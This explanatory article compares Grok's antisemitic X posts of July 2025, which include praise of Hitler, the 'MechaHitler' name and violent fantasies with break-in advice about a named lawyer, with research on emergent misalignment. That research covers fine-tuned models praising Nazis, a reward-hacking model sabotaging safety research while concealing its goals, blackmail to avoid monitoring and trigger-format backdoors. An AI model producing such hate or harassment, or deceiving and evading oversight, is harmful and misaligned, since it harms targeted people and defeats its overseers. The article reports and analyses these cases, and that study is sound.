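# Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 and the emergent misalignment findings: two news events compared

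## The two events and the question they raise

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler in public replies to X's users. More than four months earlier, a group of AI researchers had reported that other chatbots could also come to praise Nazis after extra training that had nothing to do with Nazis or politics. Those chatbots were answering the researchers' own test questions. Ministers, courts and customers acted on Grok's posts within days, while the research finding led to follow-up studies and was eventually published in *Nature*. An obvious explanation for the difference is that millions of people used Grok and no product ran on the research models. How far that explanation holds depends partly on how similar the outputs were and on what counts as public use.

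Anyone on X can ask Grok's account a question, and everyone else can read the reply. According to xAI's chronology in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July and ran for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. In that time Grok endorsed Hitler, treated Jewish surnames as grounds for suspicion and called itself "MechaHitler", after a villain in the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed outdated instructions that the update had brought back. The company now belongs to SpaceX and is called SpaceX Super Intelligence, as the Virginia Attorney General's Office notes in *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*.

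The research finding is called emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model has learned one narrow harmful task. Jan Betley and seven colleagues further trained existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on computer code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, answered that AI should enslave humans and, in some replies, expressed admiration for Nazi leaders. The programmer Willison (2025) quoted the paper's abstract on his blog on 25 February 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a follow-up study, reports that experts failed to predict the result in a pre-registered survey.

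### How developers build a chatbot

A chatbot such as Grok or ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that continues a piece of text with words that are likely to come next. The program converts the text into numbers and combines them with a very large set of stored numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for every possible next word. It then picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

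Developers set a model's weights through training, not by hand. In the first stage, pretraining, the program processes an enormous quantity of books, academic papers and social media posts. At each step it predicts the next word, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Over many repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts and styles of writing, including unpleasant ones. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who once worked at Twitter, told Engadget that a model exposed to hateful material in pretraining can imitate the worst people on the internet (*How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*). xAI trains Grok partly on posts from X, but Messing would not say that those posts had made it more hateful, because outsiders do not know what the training data contain.

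A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but that does not make it a useful assistant. Developers therefore train it further on a much smaller dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. This step, called fine-tuning, changes the same weights that pretraining set. Because the model uses those weights for every subject, an adjustment meant for one subject can change its answers on others. Betley's group used fine-tuning with deliberately bad examples.

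The system prompt is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the developer places before the user's message. The model processes them along with the conversation, and they don't change its weights. A system prompt can set a tone or forbid a topic. xAI had recently added a line to Grok's that told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims as long as it could substantiate them, and deleted the line after the posts appeared. A developer can edit a system prompt in minutes, but changing the weights requires more training or a return to an older copy of the model.

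A bad answer can come from the model's weights or from the text in front of it when it answers. Engineers can distinguish the two, up to a point, by changing one and holding the other fixed. If the same weights behave well once a suspect line is removed from the instructions, that line was at least part of the cause. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 12 July, xAI said that tests of this sort had identified the lines responsible. With emergent misalignment, the evidence suggests that the cause is in the weights. *Re-Emergent Misalignment (2025)* recounts that models did not become harmful when fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as teaching material. *Alignment Pretraining (2026)* suggests that the cause is fine-tuning in particular, since four models with different pretraining all became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful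 datasets, which included bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

Whether the fault lay in Grok's instructions or its weights was contested from the start. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces a post from the day of the apology in which Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Messing also thought a change in training was a likelier cause than one line of instructions. Both accounts could be partly right, since an instruction to match the tone of an extremist post can only draw out language that the weights can already produce. Which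 cause contributed more matters for the comparison because, unlike a fault in one product's instructions, a fault in the weights carries over to every product that uses the model.

### What deployment brings with it

Deployment means making a particular version of a model available to people outside the team that built or studies it. Many millions of people used GPT-4o through ChatGPT, but they did not use the copies that Betley's group had fine-tuned on insecure code. Saying that Grok drew the stronger reaction "because it was deployed" combines several factors that can occur separately.

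One difference between the two events is the audience. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for Grok in the last quarter of 2025, some months after the Hitler posts. Audience size doesn't show whether the output harmed or insulted anyone, but Grok's July posts did have targets. They abused Jews above all, and in the same few days also the Polish prime minister and the Turkish president. When a fine-tuned research model praised Nazis, its readers were researchers who had set out to see what it would answer.

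A deployed chatbot also has a company behind it that can apologise and repair the product, or refuse to. In the experiments, it is not obvious who was responsible for the model's behaviour. OpenAI made GPT-4o, and Betley's group gave it the damaging training and then published the result as a warning.

Much of the law that applies to chatbots takes effect only when a company offers a service to the public. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms with very large numbers of users, which must assess and reduce the risks of their services. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the European Commission has found ChatGPT large enough for these duties, one of a group of services that brought the total to 28. X already had them, but Vergnolle found that none of its three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although the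 chatbot is built into the platform. In Britain, the communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), receives quarterly reports from X on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content, and is also investigating Grok. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon are suing Musk's companies under consumer protection statutes. Such statutes would hardly apply to a laboratory model with no consumers.

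Finally, Grok was a product with customers who could leave, while Betley's fine-tuned models had none. After the July posts, the US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, dropped a plan to give its employees access to Grok.

### The reactions under comparison

Reactions to the two events fall into three groups, which differ in who reacts and how much effort it takes. The press and public reaction covers news reports, commentary, statements by advocacy groups and what ordinary users wrote. It is quick and takes little effort, and its volume is a poor measure of how long people stayed concerned. The governmental reaction covers what ministers, legislators, regulators, prosecutors and courts did in their official role, from a critical statement to a ban or a fine. The commercial reaction covers decisions by customers, business partners and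 AI companies, including a company's decision to change its own product or testing.

Governments belong to two of these groups. An agency that cancels a purchase is acting as a customer, so its decision counts as commercial, but opening an inquiry is the act of a public authority. The distinction matters in Grok's case because one government can do both, or can investigate a company through one department while buying from it through another.

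### Two rival explanations

The deployment explanation is that Grok drew the stronger reaction because the public was using it at scale. On this view, if Betley's group had found Grok's exact words in a test transcript, they would have been treated as one more research result, and if a popular chatbot had posted the research models' answers under its own name, the uproar would have been about as great as the one over Grok. The content explanation is that the reaction was stronger because of what Grok wrote and about whom. If so, an equally popular chatbot with milder failings would have drawn much less anger.

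Nobody can swap the two events, so the evidence has to come from similar cases. The deployment explanation would be stronger if similar praise of Nazis drew little notice in tests but a great deal in public, and if the people who reacted cited Grok's reach or X's legal duties. It would also be stronger if reactions to the research grew when the behaviour appeared in a product that people used. This assumes that the outputs were alike. If Grok's posts singled out real people for abuse while the research models gave general answers about history, then the events differed in both content and deployment, and we could not tell from the reaction which of them mattered.

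The most useful cases for testing the content explanation are those in which the output changed but the product did not, as with Grok, whose owner and platform stayed the same throughout. In May 2025 it inserted remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies. In July it praised Hitler. Over the following winter users had it undress people in photographs, including children, and Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. If the official response grew heavier as the content grew worse, content must have had some effect. The test is imperfect, though, because the images harmed identifiable people, which was possible only because anyone on X could use the tool.

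The reasons officials give are weaker evidence than they seem. A regulator will cite reach if its statute concerns large platforms and the words if its statute concerns hate speech, whatever prompted it to act.

In some cases the two explanations may work together. French police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026 in an investigation that covers Holocaust denial by Grok, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Holocaust denial is a crime in France only when it is public, so the offence depends on both the words and the audience. Musk's fame fits neither explanation well, because a chatbot with as many users but an obscure owner might have posted the same words and received less attention.

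### Timeline

Most of the official steps in 2026 concern the sexualised images, in whole or in part, so they don't show how officials responded to the Hitler posts. The European Commission's 120 million euro fine against X under the DSA in late 2025 was for deceptive design in X's blue checkmarks, as Cook and Chan (2026) explain in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, and was unrelated to Grok's antisemitism. The Paris investigation grew out of complaints about X's algorithms and data, and passed to investigating judges in May, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). On the research side, Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) announced the journal publication of the emergent misalignment experiments.

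| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2025 | The preprint on emergent misalignment reaches a wider readership | Willison |
| May 2025 | Grok brings up "white genocide" in unrelated replies; xAI blames an unauthorised change to its prompt | Engadget |
| 4 July 2025 | Musk announces that Grok has improved "significantly" | Maginative |
| 7–8 July 2025 | An update goes live; Grok praises Hitler; xAI pauses its replies | Engadget |
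| 12 July 2025 | xAI apologises and blames the instructions; Musk blames the underlying model | The Decoder, Maginative |
| 15 January 2026 | A press release announces the experiments' publication in *Nature* | Nature Asia |
| 3 February 2026 | French police search X's Paris offices | Indonesia Tribune |
| 7 May 2026 | The Paris prosecutor announces a judicial investigation into X | Reuters |
| October 2026 | Britain's regulator reports on X's handling of hate content and on its Grok investigation | Ofcom |
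| 23 November 2026 | Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's companies over sexualised images | Rankin |
| Early December 2026 | An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools takes effect; the Commission's Grok investigation is still open | Vergnolle |

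## What Grok posted on 8 July 2025 and what xAI said caused it

### From Musk's announcement to the shutdown

In June 2025 Musk complained publicly that his chatbot, Grok, leaned left. Grok had told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised changes, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On Friday 4 July he announced an improved Grok and told users to expect a difference in its answers. He did not say what xAI had changed, and neither did the company in the explanation it published eight days later.

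Users noticed a difference in Grok before 8 July. On 5 July, a user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and slipped subversive themes into its films. Grok answered that Jewish executives "dominate leadership" at the major studios. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) dates this reply to 5 July, before xAI had made either of the changes later blamed for Grok's posts.

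The first of those changes was to the public system prompt. xAI had published Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub since the chatbot's failures in May, so outsiders could read the new version. It contained the line permitting "politically incorrect" claims and an instruction to assume that viewpoints taken from the media were biased. An earlier version had a weaker instruction, not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune dates the new prompt to Monday 7 July and NPR to Sunday.

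The other change was the update late Monday night, which the public learned of only from xAI's apology. Company staff saw the bad replies on Tuesday morning. Later that day Grok stopped answering in text and replied only with images, and then the images stopped too. xAI puts the shutdown at 3:13 pm Pacific time. NPR reports that the Grok account announced that evening that xAI was deleting the offending replies and had taken steps to block hate speech before it was posted. The company launched its next model, Grok 4, the following night.

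### The posts

X deleted many of the replies, so the fullest record of their wording is a letter that members of the US Congress sent to Musk on 11 July. Josh Gottheimer's office published the letter in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025).

The exchange that drew in the far right began when a user posted a screenshot of a TikTok video in which a woman reacted to an insult about women in the military, and another user asked Grok, "Who is this lady?" According to Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update*, Grok named her as Cindy Steinberg, linked her to an X account and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in that month's Texas floods. It then added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." People on the far right use "every damn time" to imply that Jews are to blame for whatever has gone wrong. When users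 asked what it meant, Grok called it a "cheeky nod to the pattern-noticing meme" about Jewish surnames in left-wing activism, according to CBS News.

The identification was false as well as hateful. NPR found that what looked like the same clip had been on TikTok since at least 2021, long before the floods, and the X account seemed to have no connection with the woman in it. One commentator described the X account as a troll account that used stolen and AI-generated photographs. Grok mistook an invented Jewish villain for a real person and blamed Jews in general for her.

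Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, drew attention to the replies with evident delight. A user replying to his post asked Grok which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem. Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question" and added that Hitler would "handle it decisively". NPR took the "problem" to be Jewish people, while the letter to Musk describes it as the X user who had celebrated the floods. If the letter is right, the question was much less loaded, and more of the antisemitism came from Grok. Elsewhere, neo-Nazi accounts goaded the bot into recommending a second Holocaust.

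The name "MechaHitler" seems to have come from a trick question in which a user pressed Grok to choose between that name and "Gigajew". Grok chose "MechaHitler – efficient, unyielding, and engineered for maximum based output". ("Based" is internet slang, common on the online right, for being boldly indifferent to giving offence.) The blogger Zvi wrote in *No, Grok, No* that saying Grok had proclaimed itself MechaHitler was a stretch, "but only a bit". He added that the trick was weak and that other chatbots would not have fallen for it. In later replies Grok used the name without being pressed, writing in one that "MechaHitler endures".

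Grok also insulted politicians in posts that had nothing to do with Jews. In Polish replies, it used obscene language to call the prime minister, Donald Tusk, a traitor who had sold the country to Germany and the EU, though it also criticised the rival Law and Justice party. In Turkish, it insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Authorities in both countries responded within days.

At users' request, Grok also wrote graphic, violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and policy researcher well known on X. It gave advice on breaking into his home and used the times of his posts to estimate when he would be asleep. Stancil counted "hundreds and hundreds" of such posts and was considering legal action, according to WSJ's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. Unlike with the Hitler posts, a private person could reasonably fear that somebody would act on these replies.

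The surviving examples are not a fair sample of what Grok wrote that day. Users could try to provoke it as often as they liked and shared the worst results, and Zvi noted that posts to Grok can contain instructions that don't appear in screenshots. Grok was also still giving ordinary answers, including some that criticised Donald Trump. The letter to Musk calls the offensive posts "numerous and widespread", but nobody can say what share of Grok's replies they made up without a count of all its replies in those hours.

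### xAI's explanation

In a statement on 12 July, which *Groks instructies* reproduces in full, xAI blamed the software around the model. Before a user's question reaches the model, this software combines it with the developer's instructions and the posts that the user is replying to. xAI said that the update of 7 July changed "an upstream code path", evidently part of this software. As a result, the software began adding instructions that the company had retired.

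The retired instructions had eleven lines. Some were harmless, such as those telling the bot to answer in the language of the post and not to promise users any action. Others described it as "maximally based and truth seeking" and told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

xAI's engineers tested the instructions and blamed three lines. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be afraid of offending the politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

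xAI mainly blamed the instruction about tone. If a user calls on Grok in an antisemitic thread, the model's input contains hostile posts and an instruction to match them, so the most likely continuation is another hostile post. Grok had other instructions and training that should have led it to refuse, but xAI said the old instructions made it prioritize the thread and "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings", including hate speech. Grok's reply then became part of the thread it had to match next time, which could make further hostile replies more likely.

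This explanation fits much of the record. Torba's followers, the people inventing names for Grok and the people who wanted stories about Stancil all supplied the tone themselves. The explanation would also account for Grok insulting politicians on both sides in Poland, since a bot that follows each user's lead would not consistently favor one side.

xAI insisted that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" and that no other service running on Grok had been affected. Zvi, writing on 9 July, offers some support, since by all the reports he had seen the private Grok that people used in a separate tab had not behaved this way. If both versions ran on the same weights, the difference must have come from what surrounded them. But it is not certain that they did. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, passes on a suggestion by the AI tester Wyatt Walls that xAI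 had quietly put Grok 4 behind the public account before its official launch. Walls's evidence was thin. It consisted mainly of a reply about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that Grok wrote as though it were Musk, and of Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions. xAI's statement does not name the model version, so it does not settle the question.

xAI said in its statement that it tests each new model by itself and again once it is connected to the X account, using simulations of the kinds of people who post there. It did not say whether the 7 July update went through these tests. The process starts with a new model, and xAI said the update did not involve one, which may be how the fault got through. Afterwards xAI deleted the old instructions, replayed the threads that had triggered Grok's posts and added checks before release. In August it was still telling lawmakers that the episode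 was "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider.

### Doubts about the explanation

Two of the posts fit xAI's explanation badly. In the first, neither the user who asked "Who is this lady?" nor the insult in the screenshot, which was aimed at women, had mentioned Jews. Matching the tone of that thread might have produced a sneer, but not obviously a remark about a surname. The model's input may have included something the user could not see, since Zvi describes a reply in which Grok referred, out of nowhere, to a post from a different conversation. The Hollywood reply of 5 July is harder to explain. The user's questions were leading, but the old instructions did not return until two days later.

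On 9 July Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". He later blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate the bot, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. Musk and xAI both traced the hateful content to users, but they differed over the flaw that let users manipulate the bot. Eagerness to please is a disposition models acquire in training, so Musk's first remark suggests a problem in the weights, which xAI soon said were not at fault, while his second suggests a problem in the instructions.

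Solomon Messing, the New York University researcher, agreed that Musk had a point about manipulation, because users are skilled at talking models out of their safeguards and developers struggle to prevent it. But he didn't think manipulation accounted for all the pro-Nazi posts. He also doubted the system prompt explanation. Relying on a single prompt to restrain Grok would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape", he told Engadget. A developer who wanted to stop a model from writing racist replies would normally do so in the training that follows pretraining, he said, or at least run a separate program to catch hateful text before it went out.

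Zvi and Read were sceptical for similar reasons. Zvi was confident that adding the "politically incorrect" line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused similar behaviour, and he thought the most likely cause was further training of the model. Read said that editing a prompt does not usually change a chatbot's whole personality. He mentioned speculation that xAI had trained Grok on replies to Musk's request for "divisive facts", though he acknowledged that retraining is expensive.

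Messing and Zvi gave these opinions before xAI published its findings, and they were referring to the line in the public prompt. xAI blamed different lines, which outsiders had not yet seen. An instruction to copy the tone of a thread full of neo-Nazis is a much more plausible cause than permission to make well-supported but impolite claims. Their specific objection therefore doesn't apply to xAI's account, but their general one does, because a model with more robust training should have refused to praise Hitler whatever tone it was told to copy. The tone instructions may have been necessary to produce the posts but not sufficient.

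*New York Times* reporters later tested how system prompts affected Grok's politics. Through its programming interface, they asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, using xAI's system prompts from different dates. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the prompts in use by 11 July had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A business version without these instructions gave fairly neutral answers. Prompts alone could therefore shift Grok's politics considerably, but not on every topic. However, the questions concerned policy, not Jews or Hitler, and the experiment did not reproduce the conditions of 8 July, when Grok's input included both the retired instructions and users' threads.

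### What Grok said about itself

Users also asked Grok why it now published antisemitic messages that it had previously refused to write, and it replied that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters". It gave nearly the same answer about the fantasies involving Stancil. The members of Congress followed up on these replies by asking Musk what xAI had altered.

The replies are weak evidence, even if they happen to be close to the truth. A language model has no log of the changes engineers make to it, so unless its training data or context describes them, it can only produce an answer that sounds likely. Such an answer was easy to produce here because Musk had announced an improved Grok on the same platform four days earlier, the user had assumed in the question that something had changed, and Grok had been instructed to be engaging.

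Grok's answers also changed with the person asking. When a user complained over the holiday weekend that xAI had altered the code to make Grok biased, it denied that any code had changed for that purpose. It later described the Hitler post as "a sarcastic jab at a troll", according to Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update*. After xAI published its explanation, Grok told users that "deprecated code" had turned it into "an unwitting echo for extremist posts", repeating the company's account in slightly different words.

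A later fault showed that some of this self-description comes from what other people have written about Grok. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet, found the jokes about MechaHitler and gave that as its name. xAI admitted the problem on 15 July in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes.

### The prompt changes that followed

xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from the public prompt on 8 July, the day of the posts. What happened to it next is less clear. According to the *Times* analysis, xAI told Grok on 11 July to rely more on its own judgement and less on second-hand accounts such as those of the big news outlets. Its answers moved further right. On 8 July it had said that the number of genders was potentially infinite, and three days later it called that idea "subjective fluff". On 15 July, the *Times* found, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again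 allowed politically incorrect answers.

The line may have returned sooner than that, because the prompts xAI released after its apology already included it, according to The Decoder's coverage of the apology. The wording was slightly stricter and required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The same prompts allowed Grok to ignore users who tried to force a partisan answer on a political question, and instructed it not to engage when it detected an attempt at provocation. These two additions address the weakness xAI had described, since a bot that follows them is harder for users in a thread to steer.

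BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports the opposite, that xAI seemed to have removed the line in the update that dealt with Grok 4's surname. Both reports could be correct, because the *Times* was following the public Grok on X, while the surname fix concerned Grok 4, and a company can give the same model different instructions in different products.

xAI's update also instructed Grok 4 to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok, of Musk or of xAI. The revised prompt, reproduced by The Decoder (2025), included a note that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". So within about a day of saying the model had not caused the Hitler posts, xAI accepted that another problem, Grok's habit of consulting Musk's opinions before giving its own, required a change to the model itself.

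Restoring the "politically incorrect" line is consistent with xAI's diagnosis, since the company had blamed the retired instructions and never that line, though doing so soon after an apology looks brazen.

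## The experiments in which narrow training led models to praise Nazis

### The original experiment

Betley's group fine-tuned GPT-4o, changing its weights but not its instructions. The training data was about 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The co-author Owain Evans (2025) explained in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk at a research workshop, that the requests read like the work of novices and the answers never mentioned the hole.

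The researchers then asked the model questions on other subjects. The best-known test has eight, including how to make a quick buck, what the model would wish for and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. Because a model picks its words partly at random, it can answer the same question well once and badly the next time, so the researchers collected many answers to each. Another AI model graded the answers on whether they fitted human values and whether they made sense. Such graders are useful but rough. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared one with human ratings of 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

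When asked about dinner guests, the fine-tuned model sometimes listed many leading Nazis and gave detailed reasons for inviting each one. Some of its other bad answers could pass for jokes, such as advising a bored user to take a lot of sleeping pills. But in an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Evans said that the praise of Hitler often seemed sincere (*Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*).

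Two controls showed that the misalignment depended on the assistant deceiving users. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed harmless, so neither fine-tuning nor programming was enough to cause it. In the classroom version, the answers were exactly the same insecure code, but the users asked for it, for instance because they were taking a computer security class. The only change was that the assistant no longer deceived anybody, and the misalignment almost disappeared.

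Betley's group also tested whether the training had only weakened GPT-4o's safeguards. They compared the insecure-code model with a "jailbroken" model they had trained to accept harmful requests. The jailbroken model accepted such requests, while the insecure-code model refused most of them but gave malicious answers to innocent questions.

The classroom control result has not held up completely. In *Conditional misalignment*, a follow-up by several of the original researchers, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the control with GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model. The model again looked harmless when they asked the usual questions. When they added a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, including one that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. GPT-4o, the original model, reached only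 0.3%, so the control still works for that model. For GPT-4.1, the classroom setting had confined the bad behaviour to questions that resembled the training data.

### How often it happened

The headline figure for GPT-4o, about 20% misaligned answers, comes from the eight questions. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Betley's group chose these questions after seeing results because they showed "interesting behavior". The group had also pre-registered 48 questions, meaning it wrote them down in advance, and on those the rate was 6%. Choosing questions on which a model has already misbehaved raises the rate, so 6% is the better estimate of how the model answered open questions in general.

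An online critic of the research put the insecure-code model's misalignment rate on the pre-registered questions at 5.7%, which matches the rounded 6%, and the jailbroken GPT-4o's at 5.2%. If these figures are right, the insecure-code model was hardly more misaligned than the jailbroken one on this fairer test.

"Emergent Misalignment" reports both rates and includes evidence beyond the eight questions. In his talk, Evans said that the insecure-code model was the only one that did significantly worse across several standard tests, including one of truthfulness, and that it kept refusing harmful requests that the jailbroken model accepted. Two models can therefore have the same overall rate and quite different faults. Evans also told 80,000 Hours that the exact rate matters little for safety, since nobody could accept a model that tries to sabotage their work 5% of the time. These are good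 answers to the charge that the model was only jailbroken, but they don't justify treating 20% as a general rate.

Later tests with new questions suggest that the effect in GPT-4o is real. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power, and had the models complete them. Training on insecure code raised GPT-4o's misalignment by 13.4 percentage points on this test and by 23.1 points on another test of deception. Evans says the effect is worse in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o.

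These figures count every kind of misaligned answer, from reckless medical advice to wishing for power over humans, so the share that praised Nazis must have been smaller. But Evans called such answers "pretty common" among the bad ones.

### Bad advice and the "toxic persona"

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that the training data did not have to be code. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and then write correct and incorrect answers to them. Only models trained on the incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The researchers used 44 of the original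 questions and a stricter definition of misalignment, so their result does not depend on the eight selected questions.

Wang's group also got the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model received higher scores for wrong answers but never saw examples of bad answers written by somebody else. A score carries very little information compared with thousands of written answers, so the group concluded that general misalignment must be easy to reach, perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it.

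To look for that representation, Wang's group studied GPT-4o's activations, the numbers the model calculates internally as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second program that breaks activations down into many separate features, each of which tends to be active for a particular kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training. They then strengthened or weakened these features to see the effect, a technique called steering, and narrowed the list to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

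They named the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a GPT-4o that had not been fine-tuned misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, sometimes mentioned a persona in that working, and one wrote that it had to adopt a "bad boy persona".

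The steering experiments are strong evidence because they change the suspected cause and measure the effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments on four models with public weights. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

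Wang's group also took the GPT-4o that they had trained on insecure code and trained it again on about 120 examples of secure code, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers. Training it on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although the advice had nothing to do with code.

Edward Turner and colleagues looked for the simplest conditions that still produced the effect. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports instead of insecure code. According to Wang's summary, they found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, and a model with 14 billion gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers made sense. The 40% again comes from the eight selected questions, so it can be compared with GPT-4o's 20% but not with its 6%. The slides for *Emergent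 Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a later study by the same group, give examples of what such models wrote, including claims that men are born leaders and that AI is superior to humans.

### Cheating on coding tasks

Researchers at Anthropic tried something closer to their usual practice, to address the objection that no company would train a model on thousands of deliberately harmful answers. As Evans described it to 80,000 Hours, they gave a version of their model Claude its standard training in programming, in which it earns a score for completing tasks. In some of the tasks it could get a high score by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also developed other bad behaviours unrelated to code. When the researchers let it work on real safety research, it tried to sabotage the project. When asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned privately that it wanted as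 much reward as possible and then told the user that it wanted to be helpful.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) adds that Anthropic's normal safety training only partly fixed the problem. The model behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned when it carried out tasks on its own, so a test with only chat questions would have missed the misalignment.

Outsiders have since reproduced the main result. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B 103 programming problems with faulty tests, so that cheating was the way to pass. The system prompt hinted at how to cheat. Misalignment rose clearly only in the runs where the model learned to cheat. They measured misalignment partly by whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid monitoring or falsely accuse a colleague.

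Both groups found that a method called inoculation prompting helped. During training, they added an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not become misaligned in other ways. This resembles the classroom control, where the same code did little harm when someone had asked for it. However, Jose and Stastny note that another replication found no measurable benefit from the method.

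OpenAI's results were milder. Wang's group trained a model to cheat on real coding problems and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but none of the broad misalignment that bad advice had caused. The realistic experiments thus support the claim that narrow training can have wide effects, but those effects were mostly lying and sabotage. Published accounts of models praising Nazis come mainly from the more artificial experiments.

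### Ninety facts about Hitler

In all of these experiments the training data contained something bad. Betley, Evans and others wondered whether harmless data could have the same effect. They wrote 90 questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him, such as a question about a favourite composer with the answer Wagner. The answers avoided politics, and none identified Hitler on its own, though together they fit only him. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these examples.

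The model began to call itself Adolf Hitler. When asked about political matters absent from the data, it gave Hitler's views, including a wish to win back territory for Germany. Evans told 80,000 Hours that about 70 facts were enough and that the method also worked with US presidents.

In another version, the researchers hid the 90 facts among 3,000 ordinary examples and gave the facts a distinctive format. The resulting model normally described itself as ChatGPT and behaved well. Dubiński's group reports that when a question used the special format, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of cases, and 11% of its answers to the usual eight questions were misaligned.

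Of these experiments, this one comes closest to producing a model that presents itself as Hitler. But the researchers chose facts that together pointed to Hitler, though each looked harmless on its own, whereas nobody steered the model towards Nazis in the insecure-code experiment.

### Good data can hide the problem

Real training data are mostly harmless, so Dubiński's group tested whether a small share of bad material still matters. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes. In one version, 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

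Researchers also trained GPT-4o on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversations. The ordinary conversations kept the rate of misaligned answers below 0.4% on the usual test questions, but the rate was 25% when researchers told the model to answer in a form that resembled computer code.

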